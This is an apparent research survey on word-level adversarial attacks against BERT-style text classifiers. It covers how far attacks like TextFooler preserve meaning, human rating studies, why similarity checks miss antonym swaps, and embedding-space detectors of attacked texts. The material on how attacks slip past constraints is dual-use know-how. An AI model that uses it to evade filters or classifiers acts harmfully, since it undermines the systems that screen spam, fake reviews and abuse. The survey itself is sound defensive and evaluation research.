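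## Whether the altered text keeps its meaning

Every attack depends on the edits leaving the correct label unchanged. If the correct label changes too, the classifier is not wrong to change its answer. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. A BERT classifier labeled a review negative, with 84% probability, when it called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable". After TextFooler replaced "hardly" with "just", the classifier labeled the review positive, with 99.8% probability. The new wording is odd, but it describes the film as memorable, so "positive" is a reasonable answer.

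### Four requirements

Morris and colleagues distinguish four requirements one might set for an altered text: it keeps the original meaning, is grammatical, involves few edits, and doesn't make a reader suspect tampering. They illustrate these with a line from Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Altered line | Fails on | Still has |
|---|---|---|
| Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? | meaning | correct grammar, few edits |
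| Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? | grammar | the same meaning, few edits |
| The same line with digits, symbols and extra letters in "compare" and "summer's" | few edits | the same meaning |
| Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? | suspicion | the same meaning |

"Gonna" looks suspicious here because it entered the language two centuries after Shakespeare. It would look normal in a text message, so whether a word meets this requirement depends on where the text appears.

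Attackers try to preserve a text's meaning because doing so usually, though not always, preserves the correct label. If the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. More often, the meaning changes while the correct label stays the same. For instance, CLARE's switch to "cable television" made a news item false without changing its topic.

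### How readers judged the early attacks

The first reports suggested that altered texts mostly keep their meaning. Jin and colleagues asked people to label original and altered texts and to judge whether each altered text was similar to its original. The labels agreed for 92% of film-review sentences and 85% of sentence pairs from SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

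Morris and colleagues think that the word "similar" misleads judges, because two sentences that share nearly all their words look similar even when they mean different things. So they asked crowd workers whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and set the pass mark at 4. For each attack and dataset, ten workers rated each of 100 altered texts that fooled the classifier. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm's averaged 2.70.

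The altered texts also did poorly on the other requirements. Half of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic algorithm's had more errors than the originals, according to a grammar checker. Workers shown a mixture of real and altered film-review sentences judged 57% of TextFooler's sentences to be computer-altered, compared with 19% of the real ones. Some of TextFooler's changes were conspicuous, such as turning "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and "Great character interaction" into "Gargantuan character interaction".

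### TF-adjusted: TextFooler under stricter constraints

Morris and colleagues then used people's ratings to set TextFooler's thresholds. Workers rated whether swapping one word for another would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. Based on these ratings, Morris and colleagues raised the minimum cosine similarity between swapped words from 0.5, the value in TextFooler's released code, to 0.9. For whole sentences, they generated altered texts at five thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and collected ratings for 100 texts at each. They chose 0.98, where people agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. They also switched to a different sentence encoder, so this number isn't comparable with TextFooler's original threshold. They rejected any swap that introduced an error according to the grammar checker.

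The resulting attack, TF-adjusted, searches exactly as TextFooler does. Against BERT, the results were:

| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TF-adjusted | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, TF-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

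TF-adjusted also had a low success rate when Yoo and colleagues built their benchmark. On SST-2, it succeeded on about 80 of 1,700 sentences, or 5%. That was too few for a detection experiment, so they left the attack out for that dataset.

The word threshold lowered the attack's success rate more than the other constraints did. When Morris and colleagues removed it, success on MR rose from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the sentence threshold instead raised success to 28.7%, and removing the grammar check raised it to only 11.6%. A better search method made little difference. With the genetic algorithm's search method in place of TextFooler's, success under the strict constraints was 12.0%, and the attack needed about 160 times as many queries. An attack's success rate therefore depends far more on its constraints than on its search method.

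Some of the remaining successes are clear errors by the classifier. Changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" turned the prediction from negative to positive, though the sentence is still negative.

Morris and colleagues conclude that classifiers are relatively robust to synonym swaps that preserve meaning and grammar. This may overstate their robustness, because the thresholds come from average ratings and so probably reject many good substitutes along with the bad ones. TextFooler flipped the classification of one negative review by changing "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", a fairly mild change, but TF-adjusted found no way to flip it. An attacker with a better way to judge meaning could use such substitutes, so success rates of 5% to 15% are closer to a lower limit than to an estimate of how often a valid attack exists.

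### A study of nine attacks

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 adults about texts altered by nine word-level attacks on sentiment classifiers. Each participant first read ten texts one at a time, five altered and five not. They labelled each text's sentiment, judged its grammar and clarity, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They then tried to pick out the altered words in other texts before comparing those texts with the originals.

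In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants gave the correct label to 71.9% of altered texts and 88.8% of originals. The researchers describe the other 28% of altered texts as ones that people would put in a different class, but people also mislabelled 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points of that 28%. Participants suspected alteration in 60% of altered texts and 21% of originals. When they knew how many words had changed, they found 52% of the changed words.

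The results behind these averages differ widely between attacks. The table covers six of the nine attacks. All its figures are percentages except those in the last column, which are ratings from 1 to 4. "Faster genetic" is a quicker version of the genetic algorithm.

| Attack | Correct label | Suspected of alteration | New grammar errors | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4 | 50.6 | 29.0 | 1.7 |
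| CLARE | 55.4 | 55.9 | 16.4 | 1.7 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1 | 63.9 | 55.4 | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8 | 65.5 | 48.0 | 2.09 |
| Faster genetic | 84.2 | 46.5 | 34.5 | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 61.5 | 50.5 | 2.47 |

CLARE introduced the fewest grammar errors of the nine attacks, but readers agreed with the original label only slightly more often than if they had guessed at random. Readers recognised the sentiment of TextFooler's texts nearly as often as that of the originals, with no statistically significant difference, even though the texts were clumsy and looked altered.

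TextFooler's success rate collapses under the standard that Morris and colleagues apply because most of its successes don't preserve the meaning of the original text. Most of them would still count if an altered text only had to keep its correct label, since TextFooler often changes what a review says about a film without changing whether the reviewer liked it.

The problem is more serious for BAE, and it also affects research on detectors. Yoo and colleagues include BAE and PWWS in their benchmark. If the correct label changed as often in that benchmark as in this survey, a detector has to flag as attacks some texts that the classifier labelled correctly.

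The attacks are probably less noticeable than the survey suggests. Participants knew that some of the texts were altered, and Dyrmishi and colleagues sampled evenly across levels of alteration, up to 40% of the words, so heavily altered texts were more common than they would normally be in an attack. Heavier alteration made people more suspicious but had no effect on how often they gave the correct label, so the label figures are more reliable. All the texts were reviews of at most 50 words.

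Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude from their survey that grammar errors don't make readers suspicious, but this looks doubtful because they may have reversed the answers to a question. They asked whether the text respected the rules of grammar, and seem to have counted "yes" as reporting an error. That would explain why CLARE had the most errors of any attack when people saw the altered texts alone but the fewest when they compared them with the originals, while the reverse was true of BERT-Attack. If the answers are switched, people suspected 73% of the altered texts they considered ungrammatical and 45% of those they considered correct, as one would expect.

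### Other human studies

Poor substitution rules only partly explain why altered text loses its meaning. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) had people write attacks by editing film reviews under strict instructions about validity. Independent judges found that only 58% of the reviews that fooled the classifier kept their sentiment. Changing the words that express the sentiment is an easy way to change a sentiment classifier's answer, and people seem to do this as readily as programs do.

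Newer word-level attacks haven't solved this. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) introduced an attack on classifiers that return only a label. Ten volunteers labelled texts altered by LBA and four earlier attacks of the same type, with 50 texts per attack from each dataset. Depending on the attack, they labelled 63% to 70% of the altered MR sentences and 64% to 91% of the altered IMDB reviews correctly, and they were most accurate on LBA's texts in both datasets. The paper doesn't report their accuracy on the original texts. In a similar check, OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the original MR sentences correctly but only 61% to 66% of the altered ones. Long reviews are probably easier to label correctly because the sentences the attack leaves unchanged still show what the reviewer thought.

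Rewriting a whole text may preserve its meaning better than swapping words. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025), 244 participants rated how realistic a deceptive statement was, given a summary of the events it described. The original statements averaged 3.89 and the versions rewritten to fool a classifier averaged 3.85, a difference well within chance. But participants compared each statement with the summary, not the original, so they could have missed changes in detail.

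### Why similarity scores miss reversals

The usual automatic score for meaning is the cosine similarity between two sentence vectors, and a single word has little influence on it. Suppose, as a simplification, that an encoder represents a text of $n$ words by adding up $n$ word vectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another. If the attacker replaces one word with another whose vector has cosine similarity $s$ to it, and which is unrelated to the rest of the text, the similarity between the two texts is

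$$1 - \frac{1-s}{n}$$

In a 15-word window, replacing one word with an unrelated one ($s = 0$) still gives a similarity of 0.93. TextAttack's version of TextFooler accepts anything above about 0.88 at that length, so no single swap could fail the check in this simplified case. An antonym scores even higher, since its vector is usually close to the original word's.

Real encoders also use word order and context, but they have the same weakness. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) compared three kinds of replacement: synonyms in the right sense, synonyms in the wrong sense, and antonyms. Similarity to the original changed in much the same way for all three, so no similarity threshold would separate the valid replacements from the invalid ones. Attacks often set theirs at about 0.85 or lower. The altered MR sentences in the LBA experiment had an average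 similarity of 0.87 to the originals, yet the volunteers mislabelled 30% of those they saw.

The attacker's search makes this problem worse because it tries many candidates and keeps those that pass the test and change the classifier's output most. Antonyms are very effective at changing a sentiment classifier's output, so if the test fails to reject them, the search will tend to find them. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) studies this problem by attacking the constraints themselves, many of which are also trained models. Learned measures of meaning have similar gaps. BeamAttack uses one to choose its final text, but Fazla and colleagues still found "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants" among its results, where the original ended in "together".

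Automatic fluency scores can be just as misleading. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) reports that its rewritten sentences matched or slightly beat the originals on automatic measures of grammar and naturalness, but ten human annotators rated them somewhat lower on both.

### Attackers who don't mind being noticed

Most of these requirements might be irrelevant to a spammer. Spam doesn't have to resemble any earlier text, and bad grammar does little harm if the recipient understands the offer. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that anyone who studies a set of attack rules as a security problem should name at least one realistic situation where an attacker would have to follow them. Morris and colleagues accept that the rules vary, and give the example of someone who distributes an illegal PDF. The readers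 know the file has been altered and don't care, as long as they can read it. Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026), in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, make the same point about abusive messages, whose senders need recipients to recognise the message but don't need to hide the alteration.

Dyrmishi and colleagues disagree for some kinds of text, arguing that fake news and phishing emails must still convince a reader after passing the filter, so clumsy wording makes them fail. This holds for attackers who depend on deceiving people, but it doesn't apply to the person sharing the PDF.

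Someone who posts fake reviews falls in between. The reviews have to look genuine to shoppers, but any wording that praises the product will do, so there is no reason to limit the edits. If only software reads the reviews, to count the favourable ones, they don't have to look genuine. But then the manipulator doesn't need an adversarial attack, because the classifier will correctly label the favourable reviews they write.

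The altered text thus needs to be grammatical and look unsuspicious only when the attacker has to deceive a reader. Limiting edits is useful mainly because it helps preserve the meaning. For any attacker, including a spammer, the text must still serve the attacker's purpose, and its correct label must still be the one the attacker wants to avoid. If a spammer edits a message until it no longer offers anything, the filter is correct to let it through.

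## What it means to be an outlier in embedding space

An embedding-space outlier is a text whose hidden representation lies where ordinary texts with the same predicted label are rare. An altered text can be an outlier even if it seems perfectly natural to a reader, and a text that seems odd to a reader can have an ordinary representation. The same text can also be an outlier or not depending on which of the classifier's vectors one examines and how one measures rarity.

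### Which space

One can look for outliers among the input embeddings, the vectors from any layer, or the final feature vectors $z$. When an attacker replaces "perfect" with "spotless", the classifier receives one familiar input embedding in place of another, but this small change can grow from layer to layer. In *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification*, Chiang and Lee (2022) found that BERT's vectors for attacked texts look ordinary until the last few layers.

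A text that is unusual at the input can also have an ordinary representation in the later layers. Training encourages these layers to keep the information that separates the labels, and they may discard the rest. A rave review of a restaurant contains words that are rare in a film-review classifier's training data, but the review's feature vector may still lie among those of enthusiastic film reviews.

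Texts differ in length, so comparing them within a layer requires one vector per text. Chiang and Lee tried both the vector at the start marker and the average over all tokens. Averaging probably hides some attacks, since replacing five words in a 160-word review directly changes only 3% of the vectors. The layers do spread the effect to the other vectors, however. The measures below work for any of these vectors, and $z$ denotes the final one.

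### Distance from the mean of a label

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, treat the feature vectors of each label as a Gaussian cloud. They compute the mean $\mu_k$ of the training vectors with label $k$, and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all the labels share:

$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} z_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}(z_i-\mu_k)(z_i-\mu_k)^\top$$

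The squared Mahalanobis distance of a vector from the mean of label $k$ is

$$D_k^2(z) = (z-\mu_k)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_k)$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ scales each deviation relative to the usual spread in that direction. A deviation of 1 contributes 0.25 to $D_k^2$ where the standard deviation is 2, and 100 where it is 0.1. The logarithm of the Gaussian density is a constant minus $D_k^2/2$, so a large distance means a low density. Lee and colleagues compute the distance to the nearest mean at every layer and combine the results with weights learned from examples.

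Their case for the Gaussian assumption starts from the classifier's own form. If the vectors of two equally common labels A and B really are Gaussian with a shared covariance, Bayes' rule gives

$$\ln\frac{p_B}{p_A} = \frac{D_A^2 - D_B^2}{2}$$

The squared terms in $z$ cancel, leaving a linear function of $z$, like the final step of the classifier. But a linear final step doesn't require the vectors to be Gaussian. Lee and colleagues also found that assigning each image to the nearest mean was as accurate as using the network's own output. This supports their estimate of where the labels divide, but it is weaker evidence about the edges of each cloud, which matter most for finding outliers.

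In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested whether image features were normally distributed and rejected normality for every class at the 5% level. Yoo and colleagues saw thicker tails than a Gaussian's in BERT's feature vectors. With thick tails, more ordinary texts lie far from the mean than the Gaussian formula predicts, so setting a detector's threshold from the measured distances of ordinary texts is safer than setting it from the formula.

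The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate because, for vectors of 768 numbers, it has 295,296 distinct entries. Yoo and colleagues use robust estimation to keep a few outlying texts from distorting the estimate.

### Distance to the nearest training text

Sun and colleagues avoid assuming any shape for the cloud. They divide each feature vector by its length and measure the distance to the $k$-th nearest training vector:

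$$r_k(z) = \left\| \frac{z}{\|z\|} - \frac{z_{(k)}}{\|z_{(k)}\|} \right\|$$

They used $k = 50$ for a network that sorts images into ten classes. The measure performed poorly without the division by length. However, the division discards information about length, so a vector that points the same way as a label's mean but is four times as long counts as perfectly ordinary.

With that network and a threshold that passed 95% of ordinary images, the Gaussian score let through an average of 38% of images from five foreign collections, compared with 29% for the nearest-neighbour distance. The Gaussian score did better on three of the five collections, but large failures on the other two made its average worse.

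For text, Liu, Dras and Zhang (2022), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations*, compare a text only with training texts that have the same predicted label $\hat y$:

$$d(z) = \min_{i:\;\hat y_i = \hat y(z)} \|z - z_i\|$$

The nearest-neighbour measure is based on the assumption that texts with the same predicted label lie on a common surface in embedding space. An attack moves a text from the surface for its old label towards the surface for its new one. The altered text should then lie further from its nearest neighbour than the original did from its own. The measure needs no mean or covariance, but it needs enough training texts to cover the surface, and distances that reflect real differences between texts.

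Liu and colleagues doubt that last requirement. Vectors capture differences in meaning imperfectly, and a text attacker changes words instead of adjusting the vector directly, so the expected gap might not appear. They therefore compute $d$ with several language models and train a detector on all the distances. Training requires examples of attacks, which a plain distance threshold doesn't need.

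### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, measure how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Let $F(r)$ be the probability that a random training vector lies within distance $r$ of $z$. The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is

$$\text{LID}(z) = \lim_{r\to 0}\frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}$$

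If the vectors spread evenly over a surface of $m$ dimensions, $F(r)$ grows in proportion to $r^m$ and the formula gives $m$. On a line, doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours, whereas in ten dimensions it multiplies the number by 1,024. In practice, one estimates LID from the distances $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\widehat{\text{LID}}(z) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

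Suppose one text has neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another at 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.8. Both average 2.5, but the estimated local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is 1.7 for the first and 8.5 for the second. Doubling all the distances would change neither estimate, because LID depends on the ratios between them. Ma and colleagues give an example of an adversarial point and a normal point that have the same values on three density measures. Both have 50 neighbours within the same radius and at the same average distance, but the adversarial point has an LID of 4.36 and the normal point 1.53.

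Attacked images should have a high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) because an attacker can alter every pixel. The altered image can leave the low-dimensional surface where ordinary images lie, and its neighbours then come from several surfaces. An attacker who swaps words has much less freedom, so the same argument applies to text only if the classifier's layers turn those swaps into similarly unconstrained movements of the embedding vector.

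The estimator assumes that $F(r)$ follows a power law near $z$. $k$ must also be large enough for a stable estimate but small enough to keep the estimate local. Ma and colleagues report that 20 neighbours from a random batch of 100 can be enough to distinguish attacked images. Those neighbours are a fifth of the batch, though, so the estimate covers a wide area around the image.

Liu and colleagues adapted the method to text by computing LID for the start marker's vector in each of BERT's twelve layers and training a detector on the twelve numbers. In image experiments, Lu, Chen and Yu found LID ineffective when the attacker had built the examples against a different network (*On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces of Adversarial Examples*, 2018).

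### Four texts in two dimensions

An invented classifier with two-dimensional feature vectors makes these measures easier to compare. The feature vectors for each label follow a Gaussian distribution with unit covariance, centered at $(-3, 0)$ for label A and $(3, 0)$ for label B, and the labels are equally common. The Mahalanobis distance is then the straight-line distance, the log-odds of B are $6z_1$, and the decision boundary is the vertical line $z_1 = 0$. The share of a label's texts that lie farther than $D$ from its mean is $e^{-D^2/2}$.

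An attacker alters a text from A in two ways. One alteration stops just past the boundary, and the other goes further. A foreign text comes from a source unrelated to the training data. The last two columns of the table refer to the predicted label.

| Text | Position | Predicted label | Squared distance from mean | Texts further out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (−2.5, 0.4) | A, nearly 100% | 0.41 | 81% |
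| Attacked, stopped early | (0.2, 0.5) | B, 77% | 8.09 | 1.8% |
| Attacked, pushed further | (2.4, 0.6) | B, nearly 100% | 0.72 | 70% |
| Foreign | (3, 6) | B, nearly 100% | 36 | almost none |

For a false positive rate of 10%, the threshold is the squared distance that 10% of ordinary texts exceed, $-2\ln 0.1 = 4.61$. The detector flags the foreign text and the text from the attack that stopped early. It passes the text that the attacker pushed further, which is closer to the mean of B than most genuine B texts are.

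The other measures rank the three texts in the same order. With 1,000 training texts per label, the nearest B text would typically lie about 0.04 from the pushed text, 0.3 from the one that stopped early and 3 from the foreign one. LID estimates from 20 neighbours would average about 2, 2.6 and 10 for the same three texts. But each estimate has a sampling error of about a fifth of its value, so LID would barely distinguish the text that stopped early from an ordinary one.

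### Adversarial, outlying, uncertain and foreign

Both attacked texts are adversarial because someone altered them to get a wrong label and their true label is still A, not because of their position. A genuine B text could also have its feature vector at (2.4, 0.6), and no score computed from that vector alone could distinguish it from the attacked text at the same point.

Whether a text is an outlier depends only on its position relative to ordinary texts. The threshold of 4.61 is set so that a tenth of ordinary, unattacked texts are outliers.

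A text is uncertain if the classifier gives the labels similar probabilities. By the log-odds formula, this depends on the difference between $D_A^2$ and $D_B^2$, whereas whether it is an outlier depends on its distance from the predicted label's mean. The foreign text's squared distances are both very large ($D_A^2 = 72$ and $D_B^2 = 36$), but the difference between them makes the classifier almost certain of B. Lee and colleagues give this as a reason not to rely on the classifier's confidence, which can be high for abnormal inputs far from the boundary.

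In the example, every uncertain text is also an outlier, because every point on the boundary has a squared distance of at least 9 from both means. If the means were instead at $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$, a text midway between them would have a squared distance of only 1, and 61% of each label's texts would lie farther from that label's mean. An attack that stops at the boundary therefore produces an outlier only if the labels are well separated compared with their spread.

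Ignoring the labels changes the result. A single Gaussian fitted to all the texts in the original example has its mean at the origin and a variance of 10 along the horizontal axis. The text that stopped early then has a squared distance of 0.25 and is the most typical of the four. Yet *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports that a score of this kind detected adversarial images as well as the label-by-label version did. This suggests that the image attacks moved the vectors in directions mostly unrelated to the choice between labels, a kind of movement the two-dimensional example doesn't capture.

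An out-of-distribution text, such as the foreign one here, comes from a different source or topic than the training data, with no attacker involved. Whether a text is foreign can depend on which differences count. Chiang and Lee point out that SST-2 is foreign to an IMDB classifier if length counts, but not if only the topic does, since both contain film reviews. A foreign text can be an outlier, like the one at (3, 6), or it can land in the middle of a label's cloud. Chiang and Lee argue that a system could try to restore an attacked text to a harmless form and then classify it, but should make no prediction for a foreign text, because it may not fit any of the labels.

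### The off-manifold conjecture

The idea that adversarial examples are outliers by nature comes from image research. Natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and researchers often picture that part as a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The off-manifold conjecture holds that adversarial examples lie off this surface.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, proposed that adversarial examples arise when the decision boundary tilts close to the surface on which the data lie. Training fixes where the boundary crosses this surface, but there are no data off the surface to constrain the boundary's angle. If the boundary runs close to the surface, a small step off the surface can cross the boundary. A random step seldom goes in the right direction, which explains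 why random noise does so little harm.

Suppose the example has a third coordinate, in which ordinary texts have a standard deviation of only 0.01. Training has given this coordinate a large weight, so the log-odds of B are $6z_1 + 200z_3$. The classifier still labels more than 99.7% of ordinary texts correctly. But moving the clean text by 0.1 in the third coordinate raises its log-odds of B from −15 to +5, and the classifier then labels it B with 99.3% probability.

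The move is tiny in straight-line distance but spans ten standard deviations, so it adds 100 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. The nearest-neighbour distance would depend on which texts are included in the comparison, because an A text would be about 0.1 away, while the nearest text labelled B would probably be more than one unit away.

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested the conjecture on images whose manifold they knew exactly. They generated letters from 1,000 fonts by shifting, rotating, scaling and slanting them, then altered the images until a classifier mislabeled them. For each attacked image, they searched for the closest image that the same process could have produced. This was almost always the original, so the attack had moved the image nearly at right angles to the manifold. Stopping the attack at the first wrong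 label was therefore not enough to keep the images on the manifold.

Adversarial examples can also lie on the data manifold, which is an objection to the view that they lie off it. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. It made no mistakes on 20 million random points. They then ran an attack that could move a point only along its own sphere, so every altered point was a possible data point with the same true label. The attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

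Gilmer and colleagues proved that errors this close are unavoidable unless the error rate is extremely low. If a model misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, this gives 0.10. The proof covers only the spheres, and whether real data behave the same way is a separate question.

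Stutz and colleagues found such errors in more realistic images as well. They trained a network to produce images from a short code and searched for a small change to the code that would fool the classifier:

$$\max_{\zeta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(\text{dec}(c+\zeta)),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to } \|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta$$

Here $c$ is the code of the original image, dec turns codes into images, $f$ is the classifier, $\mathcal{L}$ is its loss and $y$ is the true label. The result counts as an on-manifold adversarial example only if the classifier mislabels it while $y$ remains its most probable label under the true data distribution. The changes looked meaningful, such as an 8 losing its tail or a pullover losing its collar, whereas ordinary attacks produced what looked like random noise. Stutz and colleagues regard these examples as ordinary generalisation errors, meaning mistakes on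 inputs that could have appeared in the test set.

They also found that on-manifold examples are much harder to obtain. An unrestricted search tends to leave the manifold because that is usually the easiest way to fool an image classifier. This suggests that adversarial images don't have to be outliers, but usually are because of how attackers search for them.

An image attacker can produce pixel patterns that no camera would record, but a word-level attacker can only produce sequences of words, some of which a person might have written. When TF-adjusted changed "film" to "films" in a negative review, the result was an ordinary sentence that the classifier mislabeled, much like an on-manifold error. The sentence's hidden representation could still be unusual, and Nguyen and Luu tested the conjecture for text in the space of these representations.

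## How attacks move a text's hidden representations

Two studies from 2022 measured where attacked texts lie in a classifier's representation space. Chiang and Lee scored texts at each of the twelve layers of BERT and RoBERTa, and Nguyen and Luu measured how far a text's final feature vector lies from those of natural texts. Both found that attacked texts are unusual by the last layer. It is less clear whether the attacks moved these texts outside the region that natural texts occupy or only into the sparsely populated area between two labels.

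### Ordinary until the tenth layer

Chiang and Lee used classifiers trained on IMDB, SST-2 and AG-News. For each classifier, they compared 500 ordinary test texts with 500 attacked texts and 500 foreign texts from the other two datasets or from Yelp. The attacked texts came from Yoo and colleagues' benchmark and were made with four word-level attacks: TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TF-adjusted.

The first comparison used word counts, with more weight on rare words, to measure each text's similarity to the average training text. Attacked and ordinary texts had almost the same similarities, since the attacks had swapped fewer than a quarter of the words. Texts from a different dataset usually scored much lower, but for some pairs of datasets they scored the same as ordinary texts or higher.

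Next, they took the start marker's vector $h^l$ at each layer $l$ and fitted a Gaussian per label, with a shared covariance, to 4,000 training texts for each label. The score of a text is its log-density under the label that fits it best:

$$S^l(x) = \max_k\; -\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\ln|\Sigma^l| + (h^l-\mu_k^l)^\top(\Sigma^l)^{-1}(h^l-\mu_k^l)\Big]$$

The determinant $|\Sigma^l|$ is the same for every text at a given layer, so the score ranks texts by their Mahalanobis distance from the nearest label mean.

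Foreign texts stood out from the first layer. With scores from layer 2, the AUC for separating them from a mixture of ordinary and attacked texts ranged from 0.86 to 1.00 for BERT and from 0.92 to 1.00 for RoBERTa. Length probably explains some of this, because a typical SST-2 sentence is a tenth as long as an IMDB review, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. Yelp and IMDB reviews are closer in length, averaging 179 and 314 words by Nguyen and Luu's count, and BERT's layer 2 still separated them with an AUC of 0.96. In later layers of the IMDB classifier, Yelp and SST-2 texts moved closer to the ordinary reviews, while AG-News items stayed far away. Yelp and SST-2 texts express positive or negative opinions, like IMDB reviews, so the later layers may mainly represent the features of a text that are relevant to the classifier's task.

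Attacked texts showed the opposite pattern. For the first nine layers, their scores were so similar to those of ordinary texts that a detector could do little better than chance. The AUC rose sharply at layer 10 and usually peaked at the last layer, where it was generally at least 0.8 for TextFooler and PWWS and at least 0.7 for BAE. The pattern held for all three datasets and both models. It also held when Chiang and Lee averaged all the token vectors instead of using the start marker's, though the contrast was weaker.

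In one example of TextFooler attacks on IMDB reviews, the scores of attacked and ordinary texts still overlapped heavily at layer 10, and only the last two layers separated them well.

TF-adjusted, the version of TextFooler with stricter constraints, was harder to detect on some datasets. Chiang and Lee attribute this to sample size, since the attack produced only 40 successful texts for BERT on SST-2 and 172 on AG-News. But a small sample makes an AUC less precise and does not systematically lower it. With 40 attacked texts, an AUC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.04. Texts that pass stricter constraints may really be less unusual inside the classifier.

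### How much the classifier's confidence reveals

Chiang and Lee also tried a much simpler score, the probability that the classifier assigns to its predicted label. For ordinary texts this was nearly always close to 1. For attacked texts it varied all the way from 1 down to the lowest possible value, which is 0.5 with two labels and 0.25 with four. Using low confidence as the sign of an attack gave these AUCs:

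| Attack | Model | IMDB | SST-2 | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | BERT | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| TextFooler | RoBERTa | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| PWWS | BERT | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| PWWS | RoBERTa | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| BAE | BERT | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| BAE | RoBERTa | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| TF-adjusted | BERT | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| TF-adjusted | RoBERTa | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

This score generally worked better than the Gaussian score from the last layer, and it needs no extra model. With two labels, it amounts to the distance from the decision boundary, so on IMDB, closeness to the boundary was enough to identify nearly all the texts from three of the attacks.

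The Gaussian score takes all 768 directions into account, so it might be expected to detect something that the probability misses if the attacks had also moved texts far in other directions. Its weaker results suggest that there was little extra to detect. But a covariance matrix that large is hard to estimate from 8,000 or 16,000 texts, and estimation errors may have hidden a real shift.

Chiang and Lee's choice of ordinary texts affects all these figures. They split each attack's successes into two halves, kept the altered texts from one half, and used the unaltered originals of the other half as the ordinary group. If that gave them too few ordinary texts, they added originals on which the attack had failed. An attack can only succeed on a text that the classifier labels correctly, so the ordinary group probably contains no texts that the classifier mislabels. In real use, the classifier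 mislabels some ordinary texts and is probably less sure of many of them.

As a rough estimate, suppose 8% of ordinary IMDB reviews are natural errors, and the classifier's confidence is as low on them as on attacked reviews. The detector would then distinguish that 8% from attacked reviews no better than chance, and its AUC would fall from 0.98 to $0.92 \times 0.98 + 0.08 \times 0.5 \approx 0.94$.

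The same choice may explain the low figures for TF-adjusted on IMDB. Its few successes were probably on reviews already close to the decision boundary, and the ordinary group consists of the original versions of those reviews. The classifier would be less confident about these originals than about typical reviews, which makes the attacked texts harder to pick out.

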